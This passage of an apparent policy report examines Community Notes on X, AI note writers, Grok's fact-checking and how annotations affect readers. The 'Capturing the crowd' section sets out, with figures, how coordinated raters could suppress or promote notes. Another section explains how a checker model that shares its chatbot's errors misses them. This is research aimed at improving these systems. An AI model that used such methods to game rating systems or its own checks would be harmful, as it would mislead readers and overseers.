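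Survey evidence supports the point about trust. In December 2021 Twitter showed users notes chosen by the bridging method and by baseline methods. The bridging notes scored about three percentage points higher for helpfulness among Democrats and about ten points higher among Republicans, the party that trusts fact-checkers least. A gap remained in a second survey the following April, when nearly 80% of Democrats but only about half of Republicans found the selected notes helpful.

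Agreement is also some evidence of accuracy. The designers cite a medical journal study that found the Covid vaccine notes it reviewed were highly accurate. But that finding doesn't cover accurate notes that never appeared, and two camps can share a mistake. If most people on both sides believe a popular myth about nutrition, a note that repeats it may pass and one that corrects it may fail. Jay Baxter, who led work on the algorithm, concedes that on uncontroversial subjects, raters will approve a note even if its source "isn't quite as good".

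The weakest step is the claim that a note without agreement would do little good. Raters are volunteers, and many hold firm views. Readers include people who have never heard of the dispute and would welcome the county's figures. Twitter's own survey suggests that such readers can learn from notes that have not passed a bridging test. People who saw notes chosen by the old 84% rule were 22% less likely than others to agree with the misleading tweet. The figure was 41% for notes chosen by the bridging method, which is a good reason to prefer bridging, but the 22% shows that notes chosen by the old rule also helped.

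Openness is the strongest part of the case for Community Notes, and it gives the system better throughput legitimacy than most annotators have. Critics can download the evidence and rerun every verdict, which few fact-checkers could allow. Its input legitimacy, which depends on who takes part, is more doubtful. A small minority of raters cast most of the ratings. The filter on raters also gives the most weight to people who usually agree with the outcome, and new contributors' ratings must match outcomes before they can write notes. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) links the switch to bridging with lower polarisation. That may mean that contributors learned to be fair, or that they learned not to express certain opinions. Critics cited by Andreou and Sirivianos argue that the system pushes raters in the minority towards the majority view.

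The objection that agreement is not truth is therefore right, but it counts more heavily against X's decisions to withhold notes than against its decisions to show them. Agreement between opponents is a good reason to show a note, because it is hard to obtain and usually goes with accuracy. But when an official record settles the question, X has little reason to withhold a note just because raters disagree. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, still supports the system and runs an AI note writer for it, but observes that the consensus rule makes the system look more legitimate while well-supported corrections on the most partisan subjects often fail to appear.

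### Capturing the crowd

So far the raters have been sincere. A group that wanted to capture the system could try to hide good notes or publish bad ones.

Truong, Wu and colleagues studied the first danger in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) by running X's published code on simulated raters and notes. Because they had set the true quality of each note, they could count the algorithm's mistakes, which nobody can do directly with real notes. When every rater was honest and rated every note, the algorithm missed only 1.3% of the helpful ones. When raters were still honest but ratings were as sparse as they are on X, it missed around 40% or more. Part of that loss is deliberate, because Twitter's designers preferred hiding good notes to showing bad ones and set the penalties accordingly.

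The researchers then added bad raters, who marked notes down for being helpful. When about 12% of all raters did this consistently, the algorithm stopped publishing helpful notes altogether. The filter meant to remove bad raters failed because there were enough of them to shift the consensus it used to judge raters. When bad raters targeted only one side's notes, they had to make up about 20% of all raters to suppress all of those notes, and the other side's notes were unaffected. When raters were more polarised, as few as 5% acting as bad raters could suppress nine tenths of the notes they targeted.

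Andreou and Sirivianos counted 1.07 million active raters, so even 5% would be more than 50,000 people. That is too many for an ordinary conspiracy, but a political movement might be that large, and its members would have the same effect without coordinating if they each marked down every correction that embarrassed their side. The simulations don't show how many real raters behave like this. Truong and colleagues also gave each rater and note a single position on a single scale, as X does, although real disagreements are more complicated.

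A much smaller group may have had some success in getting notes hidden in Britain. Indicator identified five accounts that opposed notes on 84 posts by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and other Conservative accounts during the 2024 general election. The five rated 97% of the corrective notes on those posts unhelpful and wrote their own notes saying no correction was needed. Two were active almost exclusively during the campaign. An unusually high share of the notes the group opposed later disappeared from view.

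Nobody has established who ran the accounts. Some of their objections were sound, some of their efforts failed, and other Conservative supporters may have been marking down the same notes. There is strong evidence of coordination but weaker evidence that these five people caused the disappearances. Without proof that the Conservative Party was involved, the evidence also doesn't show that the party captured anything.

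Selvam and colleagues, from Stanford University and X, examined the opposite danger, that a coordinated group could get poor notes published. They tested the core formula in a simulation with real ratings. Fewer than ten additional ratings could have pushed up to 10.7% of the notes that scored below the median over the threshold, or 7.0% under more cautious assumptions. No note that raters had clearly rejected was at risk, so the vulnerable notes are among the many mediocre ones on which raters have not settled.

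The test left out X's other defences. X looks for accounts whose ratings are suspiciously similar, rechecks scores without its most active raters, and requires several favourable ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale. Because of this research, X also added a check that compares a note's overall score with its score among raters X invited to judge notes. If the two scores differ too much, the note stays hidden. This check is harder to manipulate because a group can't easily control which notes X asks it to rate.

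This seems a sensible defence, and X released it as open code before the paper appeared. But the case for it rests on an estimate of how much harder it makes an attack, not on attacks it has stopped. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes, which gave them unusual access but also a reason to present the problem as manageable. Most of X's checks also work by keeping notes hidden, which protects readers from bad notes. Except where X discards suspicious ratings, these checks do little to stop people who want to suppress a good note. Each new check may even help them, because good notes have to pass it too.

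### The ballot deadline and the wage claim

Suppose someone posts screenshots of Statements A and B on X, and contributors propose notes on both. The table uses the same simplified example as before, with invented approval rates.

| Proposed note | Camp at −0.5 | Camp at +0.5 | i_n | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the correct deadline, with the official page | 85% | 85% | 0.55 | Shown |
| A: the same note, after one party disputes the deadline | 90% | 30% | 0.30 | Hidden |
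| B: "Most studies find effects close to zero" | 90% | 30% | 0.30 | Hidden |
| B: "Some workers do lose pay" | 30% | 90% | 0.30 | Hidden |
| B: "Estimates vary by worker, period and place" | 75% | 70% | 0.425 | Shown |

The note on Statement A could fail even if the law stayed the same, if a party began telling its supporters that late ballots count or that the election office was lying. The Los Angeles case makes that a realistic worry. For a claim like this, the official page is better evidence than any vote by raters, and raters help most by checking that the note quotes the page correctly.

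For Statement B, the algorithm picks the vaguest note, and would do so whatever the studies had found. If the evidence is mixed, that note is fair and perhaps the best any annotator could write. If the evidence strongly favours one camp, the note is true but leaves out the main finding. Bridging is a reasonable way to find wording that both camps will accept, but it can't determine which camp is right about wages.

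A developer that copied this system for private chatbot answers would have to send the answers to raters, which could make the system harder to capture. X had to add invited raters to a system built on volunteers, whereas a developer could invite a random sample of users from the start and choose which notes each of them sees. A campaign could not then direct its supporters to a particular note.

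The make-up of the sample would matter even more than on X. The algorithm bridges whatever disagreement it finds among its raters. If nearly all of a chatbot's users came from one political camp, the main division in their ratings might be between people who like long answers and those who like short ones, and a note on Statement B could earn a high score without any opponent reading it. The developer would need to recruit raters who aren't its customers and publish their ratings, as X does, so that others could check who had agreed with whom.

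## Verdicts by AI systems: machines that write notes and check claims

AI systems do two jobs in annotation. An AI note writer drafts a note and leaves the verdict to human raters. A chatbot that answers "is this true?" gives the verdict itself, and the person who asked may never see a second opinion. X's own Grok models now do both jobs on a large scale. Success at drafting is weak evidence that a model can give verdicts, because most drafts never win raters' approval.

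### How a machine becomes a note writer

X announced its AI note writers in July 2025, promising that bots "must earn the ability to write notes" (BetaNews, *X turns to AI-powered bots to write Community Notes to clarify posts*). The first AI writer started that September. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* explains the procedure. It was written by Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X and Grok.

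Anyone can apply with an X account that has a verified email address and phone number and doesn't already belong to a contributor. The applicant's software first writes practice notes, and X's software runs three tests on the latest 50:

- At least 95% of the notes must have links that work.
- At least 98% must get past a classifier that looks for harassment and abuse.
- A model trained on past ratings scores how well each note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. At least 30% of the notes must beat the weakest fifth of the notes X has shown publicly, and no more than 30% may score below the weakest twentieth.

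None of these tests shows whether a note is true. A link can work without supporting the note, and X relies on raters to notice when this happens. By June 2026, 65 accounts had begun the process, 32 had published a note for rating, and 19 of those 32 were still active.

AI writers can only write notes on posts from feeds that X sends them. These feeds contain posts that users have questioned, either by requesting a note or by asking Grok whether the post is true. The smallest feed has about 430 posts a day, and the largest, which only writers with a good record can use, has about 24,000.

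X also limits how many notes AI writers can submit each day. It scores each writer by subtracting its rejected notes from its approved ones and dividing the result by all its notes that had a fair chance of a verdict. A writer with 30 approved and 10 rejected notes out of 200 scores 10%, which allows 50 notes a day. A score of 20% allows 500, the maximum. Human raters see a label saying that AI wrote the note, and the bridging algorithm treats their ratings as usual.

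X has since let AI and human contributors work on the same note. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) describes Collaborative Notes, which X introduced in February. When a contributor requests a note, an AI system drafts one and other contributors rate it or suggest changes. The system then decides whether a revised version is a meaningful improvement, so it partly controls which human suggestions are kept.

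### How well the drafts do

The R Street Institute studied the programme's first seven months, to March 2026, when 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes. X showed the public 18.0% of these notes, compared with 8.9% of the notes people wrote. Among notes that reached a verdict, raters found 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human ones helpful. On politics, X showed 15.8% of AI notes and 5.7% of human notes. Raters who disliked an AI note were less likely to call it argumentative or biased than those who disliked a human one.

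The first comparison is unfair to human writers. In the study, 17.6% of human notes argued that the post was fine, and Wack and Warren (2026) point out in *Fact-check?* that X's rules never let such notes appear. Every AI note called its post misleading, since X gives AI writers no other option. Excluding the human notes that defended posts raises the human rate to about 10.9%, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

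The second comparison covers only the one-fifth of AI notes that reached a verdict. It excludes notes that too few people rated and notes that divided raters. It may also overstate the success of AI writers that delete notes before raters can reject them. By June 2026, X's own AI writer was checking ratings every minute and deleting notes with poor early ratings, sometimes after only three ratings. If large AI writers were already doing this in the months R Street studied, part of the 88.8% reflects these deletions.

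AI and human writers also chose different posts, so Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written on the same posts. In the raw figures, X showed 18.0% of the human notes and 13.1% of the AI notes. But the human notes were usually written first and had collected nearly twice as many ratings on average, and X's formula pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero.

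Li and Bakker therefore compared individual ratings. On a scale from 0 to 100, AI notes scored about ten points higher than human notes among politically neutral raters, almost as much higher among raters on the left, and only about one point higher among raters on the right. The small advantage on the right matters because a note needs support from both sides. When the researchers kept only raters who had judged every note on a post, 2.4% of AI notes and 1.9% of human notes would have appeared, a difference that could be due to chance. AI drafts seem at least as good as human ones at winning approval, but probably not twice as good.

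All of these figures measure approval, and a note can win approval without being accurate or necessary. Half of the unhelpful ratings on AI notes in R Street's data included the complaint that the post didn't need a note. One AI writer correctly gave the origin of a meme character but missed the joke. CJR found a draft, written months into Donald Trump's second term, that said his presidency had ended in January 2021. An AI writer also produced the false note about MSNBC's video of the Boston protest, and later posted a correction with a screenshot of its own error. Raters approved neither draft.

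More drafts have not solved the deadlock problem either. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports on a study of false claims about the November midterms by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. Community Notes failed to flag 93.1% of the claims studied, when AI writers were producing about half of all notes.

### One company writes half the notes

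Indicator found that in the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all the notes visible on X. It believed that a small group of hobbyists and researchers ran the accounts. R Street did not know who ran them, but it still argued against state AI laws, partly by saying the laws would burden the small operators behind the most productive AI writers.

Most of these notes later turned out to come from X itself. DiResta reported in October that the company runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme. A month earlier, Miller and colleagues had reported that their Community Writer, which uses several accounts, wrote 41% of all the notes proposed in June and 52% of those that X showed. It submitted notes on more than 1,300 posts a day, so X's limit of 500 notes a day evidently applies to each account, not each operator. Small operators may have mattered more before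 March, when R Street's data end, but those data are a poor description of the programme since then.

X argues in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, a paper its employees helped write, that trust depends on who rates the notes, not on who writes them. Miller and colleagues add that users' requests determine which posts AI writers see, and that the Community Writer runs on public code and has no private access to X. AI writers have helped raise the number of notes X shows each day by 86%, but 30% of the posts with a visible note still had drafts only from human writers. Keith Coleman, who leads the product, told Indicator that "people clearly value notes from AI writers".

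Raters can refuse any note and outsiders can rerun the scoring, which is a good answer to the worry that X could publish whatever it wrote. But raters can't approve a note that nobody proposes. In June the largest feed contained 682,889 posts. The Community Writer's filter passed 116,649 of them, its models drafted notes on 76,787, and it submitted notes on 8,981. Raters approved notes on 946. X's software had dropped almost 99% of the posts before any rater saw a draft from it.

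Most of those posts probably didn't need a note, and people or rival AI writers could still have written one. But the filter learned from past outcomes to predict whether a post will end up with an approved note, so it is likely to pass over subjects on which raters usually deadlock, including some of the most consequential political claims. It also takes account of how often an author's earlier posts attracted notes, so a person whom contributors have watched closely in the past may get more attention in future.

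Volunteers may not fill the gaps. On 42% of the posts with a visible note, only AI writers had proposed one. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people saw the AI note and felt no need for another. But some volunteers may have stopped writing notes, a risk that *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* had raised.

The Community Writer also influences wording. One of its two models, a version of Grok called CN Grok, was trained on past ratings to write notes that people find helpful. For Statement B, that immigration lowers native workers' wages, it would probably learn to write the vague note that both camps accept. Three of the people behind the Community Writer warned in 2025 that such training could produce bland notes, or persuasive ones that were wrong. Their 2026 evaluation measured approvals, views, ratings and speed, but not accuracy.

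Human rating still gives legitimacy to the notes that appear, but much less to the choice of posts, which now depends heavily on one company's software. X could improve this by limiting each operator's share of notes rather than each account's, naming the operators, and letting outsiders check a random sample of the posts its filter dropped.

### Asking a chatbot for the verdict

Anyone on X can tag Grok under a post to ask whether it is true, and usually get an answer in the thread within seconds. *@Grok Is This True?*, by Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand, is the largest study of these requests. Its latest version, cited by Wack and Warren, counts 1,555,275 requests in English to Grok and its rival Perplexity between February and September 2025. Each answer reaches few people, though, and most users do not ask regularly. *Asking Grok*, by Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026),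 found that 76.8% of the people who tagged Grok for any purpose in spring 2025 did so only once in the sample.

For most questioned posts, Grok's verdict is the only one available. Wack and Warren collected a tenth of the fact-check requests made in January and February 2026. The requests they collected concerned 29,294 original posts that were still online, and only 3.3% of those posts had a visible Community Note. Grok had given about 30 answers for every post with a visible note.

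Grok can also confirm that a post is accurate, which notes on X can't do. When it gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts true. Contributors had written 2,981 notes defending posts in the sample, but X could not display any of them. People who wrongly doubt a true statement also need correcting, and a system that only flags falsehoods doesn't help them. However, the 51.4% figure depends on Grok's own judgement, and about a quarter of the requests were rhetorical or contained no real question.

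Grok is much less transparent than Community Notes about its reasons. Only 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. Verdicts without a named source or link are hard for readers to contest.

Renault and colleagues asked three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 of the posts. Grok 3's verdict matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers matched each other 59.3% of the time. In an earlier version of the study, with 100 posts, the gap was wider, at 54.5% against 64.0%. The similar rates in the newer version don't show that Grok was right, because professionals who disagree on about four posts in ten are a weak standard. They may have disagreed because many of the posts were ambiguous.

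Chatbots also disagree with each other. In the earlier version, Grok and Perplexity gave matching ratings to 52.6% of the posts that both had rated, and on 13.6% one rated the post true and the other false. Wack and Warren found much more agreement when they looked only at posts where Grok gave a definite verdict. Among those Perplexity could resolve, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Like human fact-checkers, the chatbots disagree mostly about claims that are neither clearly true nor clearly false.

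People who ask Grok for fact-checks are more often Republicans, and those who ask Perplexity are more often Democrats. Users from both parties are more likely to question Republicans' posts, and both chatbots are more likely to rate those posts inaccurate. Since the chatbots come from rival companies, one company's politics are unlikely to explain the shared pattern in ratings. But the two models probably learned from many of the same texts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

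A single accuracy score also doesn't show how much a chatbot's answers can vary from one request to the next. Suppose 30 people ask a chatbot about the same post, and each answer independently has a 97% chance of being right. There is about a 60% chance that at least one person gets a wrong answer, which they can screenshot and share.

Breaking news is even harder to check. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes the difficulty Grok had in June 2025, when AI-generated footage of strikes was circulating alongside old war videos. Grok has had several new versions since then. Indicator thinks Grok's verdicts may be right more often than wrong over many posts, but strongly advises against relying on a single verdict for fast-moving news or images of conflict.

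Chatbots may also be drawing volunteers away from Community Notes, and so weakening the group of people who check other AI products. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who projected the trend from the three months before Grok joined X's conversations in March 2025. Over the next three months, note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below that projection. Other changes on X at the time could have contributed, and Renault and colleagues, who saw a similar fall, don't claim that Grok caused it.

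### Where the machines get their facts

Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which 15 models had to predict the ratings PolitiFact had given more than 6,000 claims. The underlying paper, *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), concluded that the models needed curated evidence to do this reliably, even when they could reason at length and search the web. The evidence consisted of summaries of PolitiFact's own fact-checks, so their success depended on checking that people had already done. Newer models may need less help, but they still can't interview a witness or phone an election office.

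AI note writers depend on people in the same way. R Street found that they mostly cite news organisations and fact-checkers, such as Reuters, the BBC, Snopes and PolitiFact. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute runs a bot that looks for fact-checks, government data and news reports, and writes nothing if it can't find a close match. *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*, in which Mahadevan publishes the bot's refusals, shows that it writes nothing on most posts. As fact-checking organisations lose money and drop subjects, bots like this will have less to find.

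Bots often can't reach the official sources that ought to fill the gap. DiResta, whose own AI writer covers election rumours, found that state and local government websites frequently block automated visitors. Social networks do too, even though an overworked official may post the only explanation of a suspicious-looking video there. The bot then has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker repeats the information somewhere it can read. When checking Statement A, which gives the wrong ballot deadline, a bot might be able to read an old news story with last year's rules but not the one page that settles the matter. Election offices could fix much of this by publishing deadlines in a form that software can read.

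### When the checker shares the speaker's mistake

A second model is most useful as a checker when it makes different mistakes from the first. Two chatbots that learned from the same web pages, or that find the same outdated article when they search, may both give a voter the same wrong deadline. The checker then approves the error, and the voter has more reason to believe it.

Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 100 wrong, and a second model, asked the same questions, also gets 100 wrong. The share that both get wrong is

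p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is the error rate, here 0.1, and ρ is the correlation between the two models' errors. If the errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and both models are wrong on 10 questions. If the models always fail together, ρ is 1 and both are wrong on all 100.

| Correlation of errors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers wrongly flagged | How often the models agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
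| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 82.0% |
| 0.2 | 72 | 28 | 72 | 85.6% |
| 0.5 | 45 | 55 | 45 | 91.0% |
| 0.8 | 18 | 82 | 18 | 96.4% |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100% |

The second model, which checks the chatbot, is 90% accurate in every row, but the number of errors it catches falls from 90 to none. Because it raises fewer objections, the two models agree more often and the chatbot appears to perform better. A developer that advertised this agreement rate would be advertising a figure that rises as the check gets worse.

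A less accurate checker can be the better choice if its errors are independent of the chatbot's. A checker that was wrong on 20% of questions, but independently of the chatbot, would miss only 20 of the 100 errors, while the more accurate checker would miss 55 at a correlation of 0.5. The less accurate checker would also raise 180 false flags instead of 45. Adding more checkers helps only with errors they don't share. If 50 of the 100 errors come from one outdated page that every model uses, ten more models will still miss those 50.

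Several existing systems use the same model, or closely related models, at more than one stage. *World's First AI Community Note*, by nathanpmyoung, describes an early bot in which Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether to write a note, checked that the linked page supported it and filtered out weak drafts. In X's Community Writer, two Grok models write the notes and another customised Grok model judges whether raters will like them. A user who doubts the resulting note may then ask Grok about it.

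Some designs reduce the risk. The Community Writer also compares a post's images with screenshots of the pages a note cites, which gives the checking model new evidence. Mahadevan's bot can cite only links returned by a real search, and ordinary code rejects any draft containing a link the model wrote itself, so this check doesn't depend on the model's judgment. DiResta uses several models to check each other and approves each note before it goes out.

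Human raters are valuable for the same reason. They make plenty of mistakes, but these tend to come from partisanship or inattention, and many raters will know that Trump is president. R Street suggests adding clearly labeled AI raters that represent different political viewpoints, and giving them less weight than people. They could help sort the queue, but if they all ran on one model, they could still share its factual errors despite their different politics.

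An AI checker would probably have to judge private chatbot answers alone, because no volunteers rate them. Forethought's proposal for notes across the internet relies on AI classifiers to predict which notes readers would find helpful. X's results suggest that such predictions are still poor. Of the posts in its four main feeds on which the Community Writer submitted a note, between 7.9% and 10.5% ended up with an approved one, even though every note had passed its filters. Many of the other notes got too few ratings, so the filters may be better than these figures imply, but the figures are little reason to let them publish notes unsupervised.

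The cheapest way for a developer to check its chatbot is with another copy of the same model. Before relying on any checker, the developer should give both systems the same questions with official answers, such as ballot deadlines in every state, and publish how often both get the same question wrong. No such answer key exists for Statement B. If two models agree about immigration and wages, their agreement may come from sound readings of the evidence or from training on the same summary of it.

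## What annotations do to readers, and whose they accept

An accurate annotation is useful only if readers notice it and change what they believe or do. Most experiments on this have tested professional fact-checkers' warnings on news posts. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) pooled 21 experiments in which 14,133 people judged true and false posts. Some participants saw no labels, while others saw warnings on a high proportion of the false posts. *Fact-checking works* (2024), by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, reports that the warnings reduced belief in false posts by 27.6% on average and willingness to share them by 24.7%. Among people with little trust in fact-checkers, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%.

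Among distrustful people, then, the labels had about half their average effect on beliefs and two thirds of their average effect on sharing. The researchers suggest two explanations, according to the British Psychological Society. People may believe a particular label while remaining sceptical of fact-checkers in general, or they may worry about their reputation if they share something with a warning on it. Worry about reputation would explain why the effect on sharing shrank less. It would not add to a label's effect in a private chat, where nobody else sees what the reader does with the answer.

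### How notes affect the spread of posts

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) studied real behaviour on X in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*. They tracked 40,078 posts on which contributors proposed notes in spring 2023. X displayed a note on 6,757 of them. The researchers compared each of these with a group of posts whose proposed notes never appeared, weighted so that the group's views, likes and reposts had followed the same course until the note went up. They estimated the note's effect from the gap that opened over the next 48 hours.

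| | Change in growth after the note appeared | Change in the post's total |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

The totals fell much less because most of the spread had happened before the notes appeared. Notes that appeared within about 12 hours cut a post's total reposts by 24.9%, but notes that took more than 47 hours cut them by only 0.1% and seem to have brought old posts some new views. Notes in simple language were associated with larger reductions than notes in difficult language. Notes reduced later growth in reposts by 55.1% on right-leaning posts and 41.8% on left-leaning ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that conservatives ignore corrections.

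A second study, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, used a different method on 237,180 posts and estimated that displaying a note reduced reposts by 61.2%. Together, the studies show that notes reduce the spread of posts, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

Neither study measured belief. Slaughter and colleagues caution that people may have become less willing to endorse a post publicly without changing their minds about it. This limits how far the findings apply to chatbots, because the voter who receives Statement A, the wrong ballot deadline, is not going to repost it. A note helps that voter only if it makes them doubt the answer and look up the right date.

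### Warnings on chatbot answers

Generic warnings seem to do little of this. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Participants saw no banner, a banner identifying the chatbot as AI, one adding that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or one that also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

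The plain AI notice had no detectable effect. The two stronger banners made people rate the chatbot as slightly less trustworthy and objective, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but did not reliably change how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict. The data do not rule out a small effect, up to about 0.2 standard deviations, on how right people felt. Personal advice also differs from a factual answer, though a user who already believes Statement B, that immigration lowers native workers' wages, may enjoy having a chatbot confirm it much as people enjoy being told they are right in a conflict.

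These results, like Martel and Rand's, show that people's stated trust in a source is a poor guide to how much it influences them. People can distrust fact-checkers and still respond to their labels, and they can lose some trust in a chatbot and still follow its advice.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on chatbots that speak for employers, hospitals and public agencies, found little support for warnings about errors. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that the review distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it, checking it successfully and acting differently. For example, a voter could read "answers may be inaccurate", agree with it, and still miss a deadline that the chatbot got wrong. Most studies measured only how far people relied on the AI.

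In one experiment in the review, 400 people worked on logic problems and estimation tasks with help from a language model. The experiment tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of words where the model's uncertainty was high, and advice that only hinted at the answer. Each reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but none generally made people better at following good advice and rejecting bad advice. Some participants grew more confident after wrongly relying on the model.

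Markers on individual answers should do better because they can distinguish a doubtful answer from a sound one. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) compared several kinds. Participants trusted answers with confidence labels or source labels slightly more than answers with confidence percentages, but the differences largely disappeared once they learned which answers were correct. Until then, they trusted correct answers barely more than incorrect ones. For links, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites some experiments in which access to sources helped people spot wrong answers, and others in which citations raised trust even though the sources gave the answer little support.

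Provenance labels can also mislead readers by making them less likely to believe true statements. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that British adults rated text as less accurate when a label said AI had written it. Earlier experiments had found the same effect even when the wording was identical.

### What readers infer when there is no label

Annotations also affect the statements they are not attached to. If a site marks some falsehoods, readers may assume that everything else has passed a check. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues tested this in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020) by asking 5,271 Americans to rate 12 true and 12 false headlines. In one group, half of the false headlines carried a notice that fact-checkers disputed them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the headlines with a notice scored 0.187 for accuracy, and the false headlines without one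 scored 0.229. In a group that saw no notices, false headlines scored 0.220. True headlines scored 0.542 in the group with notices and 0.530 in the group without.

Those effects are tiny, perhaps because many people overlooked the notice. A second experiment, with 1,568 people who sometimes share political content, showed one group a red "FALSE" stamp on three quarters of the false headlines. That group would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped headlines and 36.2% of the unstamped false ones, compared with 29.8% of false headlines in the group that saw no stamps.

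A stamp therefore lowered sharing by 13.7 percentage points, and a missing stamp raised it by 6.4. If s is the share of falsehoods that get a stamp, the two effects cancel when

13.7s = 6.4(1 − s)

which gives s ≈ 0.32. By this estimate, labelling fewer than about a third of falsehoods would increase the sharing of false headlines overall. Most real annotators label far fewer than that, but the estimate probably exaggerates the danger to them. Participants knew that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines, so a missing stamp was good evidence of truth. As Pennycook and colleagues accept, people who think most headlines go unchecked have less reason to draw that conclusion.

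Adding "TRUE" stamps removed the problem. Sharing of unstamped false headlines fell to 26.9%, and the proportion of participants who thought unstamped headlines had passed a check fell from 38.3% to 16.0%. But people also became less willing to share unstamped true headlines. A developer that annotates only some of its chatbot's answers could copy the useful part of this design by marking the rest as unchecked, so that the voter does not assume an unannotated answer about the ballot deadline has passed a check.

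### When the label is wrong

Wrong or uncertain labels can do more direct harm. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 2,159 Americans saw 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, which is now several generations old. It correctly labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines. It labelled three of the true ones as true, four as false and 13 as uncertain.

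Belief fell by 12.75 percentage points for the four true headlines that ChatGPT labeled false, and rose by 9.12 points for the two false headlines on which it gave an uncertain verdict. With so few headlines, a different selection might have given different figures. Discernment, the share of true headlines people believe minus the share of false ones, fell by 4.5 points overall, which could be due to chance. Fact-checks by people raised discernment by 18 points, almost entirely by increasing belief in true headlines, so an annotator that flags only falsehoods loses that benefit.

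The closest retest, *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), used GPT-5.1 with live web search. In two experiments, 705 people rated their trust in headlines from 1 to 5 before and after questioning a chatbot about each one. The chatbots had to label each headline true, false or unverifiable and cite professional fact-checkers where possible. They labelled between 80% and 91% of true headlines correctly, and between 85% and 91% of false ones.

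| Headline and verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| True, called unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False, called unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

The newer chatbots helped people much more often, because they were usually right. A verdict of "unverifiable" now lowered trust in false headlines, which partly eases DeVerna's worry about hesitant verdicts, although its effect on true headlines was inconsistent. Confident mistakes are still a danger, since a wrong verdict of "false" reduced trust in a true headline at least as much as a correct one reduced trust in a false headline. Readers evidently couldn't tell wrong verdicts from correct ones, even though they could ask for evidence. Participants rated the same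 headlines before and after using the chatbots, so some of the change may reflect their sense of what the researchers wanted.

### One million answers

A checker can be right about most answers and wrong about most of the answers it flags. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers, of which 2%, or 20,000, are misleading. A checker catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980,000. It produces 18,000 correct flags and 49,000 false ones, so only about 27% of its flags are right. In general, the share of flags that are right is

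bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

where b is the share of answers that are misleading, c is the share of those that the checker catches, and f is the share of sound answers that it wrongly flags. When misleading answers are rare, f matters most.

| Catches | Wrongly flags | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Misleading share of unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 18,000 | 49,000 | 27% | 0.21% |
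| 90% | 0.1% | 18,000 | 980 | 95% | 0.20% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 10,000 | 980 | 91% | 1.01% |

With the first checker, someone who asks ten questions a day sees about two flags every three days. If they look into the flags, they will find that nearly three in four are mistaken and will probably learn to ignore them, including the one on the ballot deadline. If they don't look into them, they will learn to doubt many sound answers. If flags affected trust in these answers as "false" verdicts did in He and colleagues' first experiment, the 49,000 mistaken flags would remove more than three times as much trust from sound answers as the 18,000 correct flags would remove from misleading ones.

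The checker in the second row gives the same reader about one flag every five days, and 19 in 20 are right, so the reader learns that flags are worth acting on. Cutting false flags this far usually means missing more errors, so the third row is more realistic. The checker there leaves 10,000 misleading answers unflagged instead of 2,000, but it may still protect more people if they heed its flags and ignore the first checker's.

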